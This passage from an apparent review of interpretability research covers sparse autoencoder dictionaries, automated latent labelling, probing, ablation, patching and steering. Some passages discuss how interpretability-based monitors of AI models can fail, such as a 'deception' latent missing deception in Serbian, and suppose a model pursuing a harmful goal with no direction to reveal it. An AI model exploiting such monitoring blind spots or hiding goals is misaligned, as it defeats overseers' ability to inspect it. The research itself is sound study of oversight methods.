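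SAEs can rebuild a signal along one direction in infinitely many ways. For example, one latent with decoder direction (1,0) can reconstruct the vector (1,0). So can two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 5/6, because their second entries cancel. TopK penalizes neither solution as long as both stay within the limit of $k$ latents. But removing the first latent of the pair leaves about (0.5, −0.67), which has a large error in a direction where the original vector had nothing. Delisle and Tan removed only this off-axis part of each top latent's contribution, and in the four models they tested this way, it accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage. Much of the latents' apparent importance to the model therefore came from how the dictionary had divided the signal.

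Such latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found that the more important ones were slightly more reproducible, so the two papers are compatible. When they removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. Removing it had little effect on the rest of the dictionary, where the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

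The $\lVert z\rVert_1$ penalty is lower for the single latent in this example, since its activation is 1 and the pair's activations add up to 1.67. SAEs trained with the penalty are more stable. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, only 0.3% of their latents were unstable, but the SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Stability may show only that the training objective clearly favours one of the possible dictionaries, not that the model's own computation divides things up the same way.

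### Splitting, merging and the cost of a latent

If the SAE in the French example has a third latent and its bias $b'$ is held at zero, it can represent French questions with their own direction, halfway between the other two. The vector (1,1) then needs one latent with an activation of 1.41 instead of two with a total of 2, which reduces the penalty. The dictionary now has a latent for French questions, and the original two are active only on questions in other languages and on French sentences that aren't questions. This would happen even in model C, whose computation doesn't depend on whether a French sentence is a question.

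In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in GPT-2 by comparing SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had no similar latent. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already covered the same information. A latent of this kind could be a narrower version of one in the smaller SAE, but some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests that the larger SAE had merged them.

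To split merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on the model's activations. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. Still, small dictionaries seem to omit some features, while large ones seem to contain latents that combine several. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

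Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that an optimal dictionary under the penalised objective never contains a latent that is active only while another is active. A "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent therefore can't both appear in an optimal dictionary if the "labrador" latent is active only when the "dog" latent is. The "dog" latent can split into one latent per breed, or it can remain but be inactive on labradors, which is called absorption. In either case, a researcher might conclude that the model has no general notion of a dog, even though the objective would have removed a latent for all dogs whatever the model represented.

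Dorrell checked some 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE of GPT-2 and found none in which one latent was active only alongside the other, on the kind of text used to train the SAE. On French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, the same SAE had such latents. So how the latents relate depends partly on the text. Dorrell also shows that with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give each datapoint its own latent, which makes the dictionary just a list of examples. These results assume an ideal encoder and the penalised objective, so they may not carry over in detail to TopK.

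### What the reconstruction misses

No SAE of a language model reconstructs the activations perfectly. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Engels and colleagues found that much of the remaining error is predictable, so it can't be dismissed as random noise. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear function of $h$ predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Small and large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens.

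The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, presumably because larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones have not. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes if the number of active latents was held fixed. When the reconstruction replaced the real activations, both parts hurt the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the model depends on what the dictionary leaves out. It is less clear what the omitted information is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the error mixes structure unsuited to a sparse dictionary with ordinary fitting failures, and that nobody has established why some of the error persists.

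Sparsity may be part of the reason. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers an idealised case in which some of the variation in $h$ is spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, and the code may use only $K$ of them. The code recovers at most a fraction of about $K\log k/k$ of that variation, and this fraction approaches zero as $k$ grows. The code can still capture a cue that lies along a single direction. If a model's reasoning is spread out in this way, an SAE could capture the words that tend to accompany reasoning but miss most of the reasoning.

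The usual score for an SAE, the share of variance it explains, can be high even when the SAE misses a lot. An SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction. The SAE left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Computation without a direction for each step

Better training may fix some of these problems. But even a stable dictionary with no error and no compounds would completely describe the model only if all of the model's computation consisted of operations on such directions, each standing for something a person could understand. This condition is the strong feature hypothesis. It includes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which has known exceptions. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

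The more fundamental objection is that a system can know something without having an internal part that represents it. A chess program may explicitly represent the board, but it still has to get from the board to a move. If it uses a stored rule about how knights move, something has to apply that rule. If applying each rule required another stored rule, the process would never end, so some of the machinery must simply behave in the right way. A program that searches hundreds of moves ahead may choose one move because of thousands of small comparisons, and it may store that choice without storing the reasons for it.

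Saying that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic latent mostly leaves open how the model recognises it. The latent might respond to Arabic letters, or it might depend on grammar, which would take far more work to explain. Other directions might make no sense in isolation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a model had a similar direction, a researcher who looked only at the texts on which it was active would struggle to say what it was for.

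None of this shows that language models do much of their work without explicit representations. In the chess example, ordinary code outside the neural network does the searching, and a literal search of that kind inside a language model's weights would be surprising. The strong hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its defenders can widen the meaning of "feature" to cover each exception. But its truth matters for one ambitious proposal in AI safety, which is to list all of a model's features and check that each is harmless. Animals behave in ways that tend to spread their genes, and most do so without representing that goal. If a model pursued a harmful goal in the same way, the list might not include a direction for that goal.

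## How features are given names

Even a complete list of a model's features would be a list of vectors, and someone would still have to work out what each one stands for. Researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages on which a component is most active, and look for something they have in common. A dictionary can have millions of latents, so nobody can do this by hand for all of them.

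In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked for a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of a passage from the phrase alone. The phrase's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, and fewer than 1% reached 0.8.

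Researchers soon applied the same procedure to SAE latents, using scoring methods that cost less. In detection scoring, a language model uses the label to predict which of several passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

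### A score worked by hand

Suppose a latent has the label "bridges", and we check it on 10,000 passages.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a bridge | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not about a bridge | 110 | 9,740 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the latent, here 90/150 = 0.60. Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label, here 90/200 = 0.45. The label is therefore wrong for 40% of bridge passages and doesn't cover 55% of the passages that activate the latent.

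Suppose the strongest activations all come from bridge passages, and we test the label on ten of those and ten random passages. It gets the first ten right. The label is wrong on only 170 of the 10,000 passages, so each random passage has a 1.7% chance of exposing an error, and the label scores 20 out of 20 about 84% of the time.

A better test would use 50 active passages, covering all activation strengths, and 50 random inactive ones. The label would get about 72% right, because most of the active passages aren't about bridges. But this test hardly measures precision. If the latent were active only on the 90 bridge passages, the label would still be wrong about the other 60 bridge passages, yet it would score about 99.7%, because a random inactive passage is almost never about a bridge.

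Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the same weakness in the original GPT-4 scores, which used five top passages and five random ones per neuron. They tested the labels of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. Among these neurons, a label's original score was almost unrelated to its results on the new tests. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

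Some labels are too vague to test properly. Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear what they cover. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing labels.

### One direction with several meanings

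A label can also fit a neuron on one kind of text and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked whole sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

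To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. However, both also found a pattern in 82% of the top-activating sets for randomly chosen directions. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

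Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore often similar, whether or not the direction means anything. Some directions had a more stable meaning. The team measured how the frequency of common words changed as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

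Labels for SAE latents can also fail on unfamiliar text, although these latents are active on far fewer inputs than BERT's neurons, which might make their labels more reliable. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, for the model Gemma 3 27B. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described meaning rather than form. These latents missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as an English rewording. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin letters. Choosing latents by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between languages, as Karne acknowledges,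 but it doesn't affect the comparison between alphabets. A "deception" label doesn't show where its latent fails, so someone who relied on it to monitor a model could unknowingly miss deception in Serbian.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A high score does not by itself show that a latent matches something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model label and score 100 latents from each SAE. For the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained network, even though the randomized models had learned nothing.

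The labels on the random networks can be accurate. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a latent that is active on one particular word, and the label can name that word. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell to near chance. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, a difference that the scores did not reflect. For the smallest models, the scores partly separated trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

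Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They set each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity to that starting point at 0.8 or above during training. One language model labelled each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating passages, and another used the label to judge whether the latent was active in each of 100 passages, half of them active and half inactive. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" fit some of the latents from SAEs with random parts.

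This result is less damaging than it looks. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a vector's squared length free to change, which may let the SAE learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, so that training could adjust only each latent's threshold and what it added to the output, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). But these latents can still have accurate labels, because the score measures how well a label fits a latent, and a label can fit any latent with a regular pattern of activity.

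The scores do provide some evidence about latents. Gerasimov and colleagues retrained the SAE and found that latents that reappeared were about 4.5 times as likely as the others to get a perfect score on new passages. The labels of these stable latents also more often described how words functioned in context.

### Can a label fail its test?

Critics sometimes call automated labelling circular because the label summarises passages that activated the latent, and researchers then confirm it with more such passages. Karne objects that earlier evaluations tested labels only on the kind of input used to produce them. The "meanings of songs" label for BERT's neuron 221 would probably have passed if researchers had tested it only on more questions from Quora.

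Researchers can test a label by looking for passages that would prove it wrong. Delisle and Tan used one language model to write labels from one set of articles and a different model to test them on another set. They gave the labelling model examples of weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest ones. The test included passages that did not activate the latent but did activate another latent with a similar decoder direction, which are much harder to rule out than random text.

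A stricter test is to write new text that fits the label and run it through the model. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about instructions for web development, but text written to fit that label did not activate the latent at all, while text about the programming language Dart did. Another latent was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper presents these two cases to promote its own labelling method, so they can't be used to estimate how often labels fail, but they show that a plausible label can be refuted.

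In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise a separate worry that a high score from a language-model judge might reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the label. *C²R* (2026) checked its judge, GPT-5-mini, against people and reports that they agreed 97.3% of the time. That agreement is reassuring, but even a competent judge will approve a bad label if the passages are too easy.

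The charge of circularity therefore applies to careless tests but not to the procedure itself. Part of the objection remains, because even the most demanding of these tests compares a label only with the latent's activations, not with what the model does as a result.

A label can also pass detection scoring without singling out one latent, because the scoring tests each latent separately. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand in two models. The latents had only 235 distinct labels, and 101 latents at 18 different places in the models were all labelled "plural nouns". The researchers' notes show that these latents were not interchangeable. One was active in algebra, for example, and another in several languages.

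McCann proposes giving the judge two passages, one that activates only the labelled latent and one that activates only a similar latent. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. Duplication may be less common in a random sample, since the researchers had labelled many grammar-related latents. Sharing a label is harmless to someone who only wants to find latents that respond to plurals. It matters more in a claim such as "the model uses its plural-noun latent to choose the verb", which could refer to any of the 101.

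### Putting whole activations into words

Dozens of latents may be active at a single token, and a list of their labels can be hard to read. Some recent methods use no dictionary and instead use a language model trained to describe the whole activation vector. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents one such method. The oracle is a copy of the studied model with extra training. Researchers insert activation vectors from the studied model at marked places in the oracle's prompt and ask a question in ordinary English. During training, the questions are about the text the activations came from, such as which words came before or after, so researchers can check the answers.

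Activation oracles can recover information that is missing from a model's output. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word during fine-tuning but did not write it. An oracle's answer comes with no indication of how much to trust it. For free-form answers, the best measure of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

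The natural language autoencoders discussed earlier, which turn an activation into English and back into a vector, also make mistakes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that their descriptions include verifiably false claims about the input, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent. This is not very surprising, because training does not reward the text for being true.

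An oracle can also miss information that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. An oracle may also add information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) interprets results by Li and colleagues as cases in which the description came partly from the describing model's own processing. For example, if a vector contained only "Dallas" and someone asked which state the text was about, the oracle could answer "Texas" from its own knowledge, even if the studied model had not yet inferred the state.

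Fluent text of this kind is mainly evidence of what information an activation contains. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces the standard prompt for the autoencoder, which calls for the "semantic content" of the vector, and so for a description. The three models described earlier produced the same activations for French questions but computed AND, XOR or neither from them, so a system that receives only the activation cannot tell them apart. An oracle that began as a copy of the studied model also contains versions of its later layers, so it might in principle do better, but questions about the source text do not train it to report what those layers compute. If it wrote that the model was about to compare two dates, that would be a hypothesis worth testing, and the fluency of the sentence would not make it more likely to be true.

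### What a perfect label would still omit

No label in the studies above comes close to predicting a latent's activation exactly on every possible text. Even a label that did would only narrow down how the network computes the latent. It would rule out the memorised list of even numbers described earlier, for example, but "even number" would fit equally well whether the network checked the last digit or divided by two.

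Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do*, note that an accurate description of when a latent is active does not specify what changes in the model's computation when someone suppresses that latent. Partly for this reason, some researchers, including Liu and Deng, derive labels from a latent's effects or from the weights around it. Huang and colleagues point out that "numerical values" could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that helps compare two numbers.

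OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it released the GPT-4 labels, and gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would be fully accurate in either case, but switching the neuron off might cause missing capitals in the first case and a wrong sentence count in the second.

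## Testing whether the model uses what a feature encodes

Switching a neuron off can show whether the rest of the model depends on it, which a label cannot show. Many claims about what models "know" rest on the weaker evidence that someone can read the information from the activations.

### Information that a probe can read

Researchers usually test whether activations encode a property with a linear probe. For tense, a researcher runs the model on sentences whose tense is known, records the activation vector $h$ for each, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the others. If this also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. But the model's next layer applies its own weights to $h$, not the probe's. If that layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix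 $W$ with $Ww = 0$, moving $h$ along $w$ leaves $Wh$ unchanged.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode information that their task does not require. They trained small, pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Networks trained on this version encoded tense about as well as networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. For one type of network, probes identified the tense of test sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training (guessing would give 50%). Results were similar for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

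Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which already reflected how people use each word. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. This was still above chance, and still about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could tell which strings contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. They did worse on smaller networks, which performed the task just as well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep useless information.

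These experiments control what the task requires, but tense might still influence a network's answers. A direct test has to remove the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes barely beat always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

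| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
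| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues also count them as important. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions, which destroys most of BERT's ability to predict words whichever dimensions are chosen. When BERT had to predict words hidden from it, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left it with 4.7% accuracy.

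Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to refute the assumption that a model uses whatever a probe can read. That result applies only to the activations just before the output, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

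### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found something similar in a BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's token vectors. Several principal components, the directions along which these averages varied most, correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A linear probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

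The probe probably succeeds because the vectors, like the latents found in random networks, still reflect which words went in. People use different words in good and bad reviews, so the probe can learn which words go with which verdict.

To rule this out, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with fresh random weights. If $k$ of $B$ copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

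$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), so the trained network has to beat every copy to pass at the 5% level. On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. The gap between the trained network and the copies widened in later layers, and with so few copies the test could easily miss a real difference. The middle layers passed when the probes predicted parts of speech.

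Passing this test shows that training made the information easier to decode. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the networks that encoded tense without needing it were also trained.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations partway through a run and let the remaining layers finish. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1. Ablation removes it:

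$$h' = h - (d^\top h)\,d$$

Elazar and colleagues applied this operation to many directions at once. Some researchers set the component to its average value instead of zero.

Activation patching replaces a value with one from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores the output of one component on this sentence, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and inserts the stored output. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Patching can also be limited to one direction. With $h_A$ from the first sentence and $h_B$ from the second,

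$$h_B' = h_B + (d^\top h_A - d^\top h_B)\,d.$$

Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction, whatever the input. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write it as

$$h' = h + \alpha m\,d,$$

where $d$ is a latent's decoder direction, $m$ sets the scale (for example, the latent's highest activation on ordinary text) and $\alpha$ is the strength.

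The best-known case of steering is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, which the public could talk to for 24 hours in May 2024. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

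The demonstration shows that the latent's direction can influence the model's output in a way that fits the label. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on this latent when processing or generating text about the bridge. Testing that would require removing the latent on text about the bridge and seeing what the model can no longer do.

Anthropic did turn another latent both up and down, one that was active on many kinds of bugs in computer code. Turning it up made the model report an error in code that had none. Pushing it well below zero on faulty code made the model predict the output that the code would have produced without the bug. The second result is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the latent, because the model stopped doing something it normally does, though the push was still strong.

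### Latents that respond and latents that steer

The inputs that activate a latent can be a poor guide to how amplifying it affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied this in two Gemma 2 models, using 100 random latents from each layer. For each latent, they found the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while running the model on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the most likely token on the list became.

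In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of about 0.000005. Turning it up a little had no visible effect on the topic, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat the word "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and when it was turned up by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

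"School school school" is useless as steering, but it hints at the latent's role. The later layers seem to have responded to the amplified latent as they would to the word "primary", by predicting what often follows it. So the latent does affect the output, and its output score is low only because "school" is not on its list. Similarly, a latent whose list began with "contact" made the model write about "lenses". Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they play intermediate roles. If so, a low output score can't distinguish a latent that the model doesn't use from one that feeds a longer computation.

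The score works well for choosing latents to steer with. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 2, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's headline claim is relative to lower scores that another team had reported for SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

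Wang and colleagues asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They rated the labels by detection scoring and measured how well 100 of each SAE's latents steered the model. The rankings of the SAEs by label score and by steering agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels also steers better in about 65% of pairs.

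These are averages over whole SAEs, so they don't directly show whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, and reported that the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. But at this stage they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement from the selection. An SAE that steered well before the selection may have less room to improve, so this is weak evidence that labels are irrelevant among the best steering latents.

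### Why one effect fits several roles

Suppose adding a direction makes a model refuse more requests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept this as evidence that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the direction is the model's refusal mechanism. The effect depends on everything the model does after the point of intervention, and some of that may be unlike anything it does on ordinary text.

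One reason is that steering often pushes activations far outside their normal range. For example, Anthropic set the bridge latent to ten times its highest normal activation. Suppose a latent's activation $z$ normally lies between 0 and 1, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 3)$. On ordinary text this neuron always outputs 0, so it has no part in how the model uses the latent. At $z = 10$ it outputs 7, and this output becomes part of the steering effect. Nobody could tell from the model's replies how much of the effect came from such neurons.

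Ablation has a different problem, because later components can compensate for the one we remove. Say one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - a)$, where $a$ is the first head's contribution. Normally the second head adds nothing. If we remove the first head, the second adds 2 and the score drops by only 1, so we would underestimate the first head's contribution by two thirds. Removing only the second head would not change the score, so we might conclude that it does nothing.

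McGrath and colleagues found that removing apparently important components of language models sometimes failed to change behaviour because other pathways took over. They named this the hydra effect, and it is also called self-repair. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the problem, because the compensation varies by input. Méloux and colleagues argue that when several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, researchers can arrive at several incompatible explanations of it.

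### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction can also produce an effect that patching the whole component would not. Makelov and colleagues describe how this happens. Some directions differ between two prompts but have no influence on later layers. Call one of these disconnected. Others could influence later layers but have the same value on both prompts, and are in this sense dormant. Now combine one of each:

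$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

Suppose an MLP has two neurons, and its output equals the second neuron's activation. The neurons are at (2, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B, so the output is 0 on both. The direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ combines the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, with the second, which is dormant on both prompts. The projection of A's activations on $v$ is $\sqrt 2$ and the projection of B's is 0, so patching from A into B along $v$ adds $\sqrt 2\,v$ and changes B's activations to (1, 1). This raises the output from 0 to 1, although patching both neurons completely would give (2, 0) and leave the output at 0.

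Patching along $v$ uses the difference in the first neuron to switch on the second neuron, which neither prompt switches on by itself. A researcher who tried only $v$ might wrongly conclude that the MLP uses this direction to pass on the difference between the prompts. In this example, patching each neuron separately reveals the error, since neither patch has any effect alone.

Real MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 entries of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They searched for directions with a strong effect and found one inside an MLP that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this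 MLP contributes very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream for the same information, and confirmed with further experiments that the model uses it. They think patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in factual recall too. Researchers can make a model state a different fact by editing a layer's weights, and other work had found that this succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so the edit can work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore little evidence about where the model stores the fact.

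Alternatively, a component in these cases might contain two directions that both carry the information but whose effects normally cancel, and the patch changes one without the other. Makelov and colleagues grant that this is possible but think it unlikely that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify as illusions under it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If Wu and colleagues are right, such illusions may be less common than the original paper suggests, and finding a disconnected part in a direction would not be enough to dismiss it. The arithmetic above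 holds either way, so a successful patch along one direction doesn't by itself rule out a pathway that the model never normally uses.

### What would identify a role

Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look alike, weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Two hypotheses about a component can likewise predict the same result for every experiment tried until someone runs one for which their predictions differ, as with the two accounts of the deception latent.

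One hypothesis about the bridge latent is that it only promotes the bridge's name as the next words. Another is that later layers use it to look up facts about the bridge. The replies about tolls and fog are compatible with both. Even if the latent only promotes the name, "Golden Gate Bridge" becomes part of the model's input once the model has written it, and the model's usual processing of that phrase could supply the toll and the fog.

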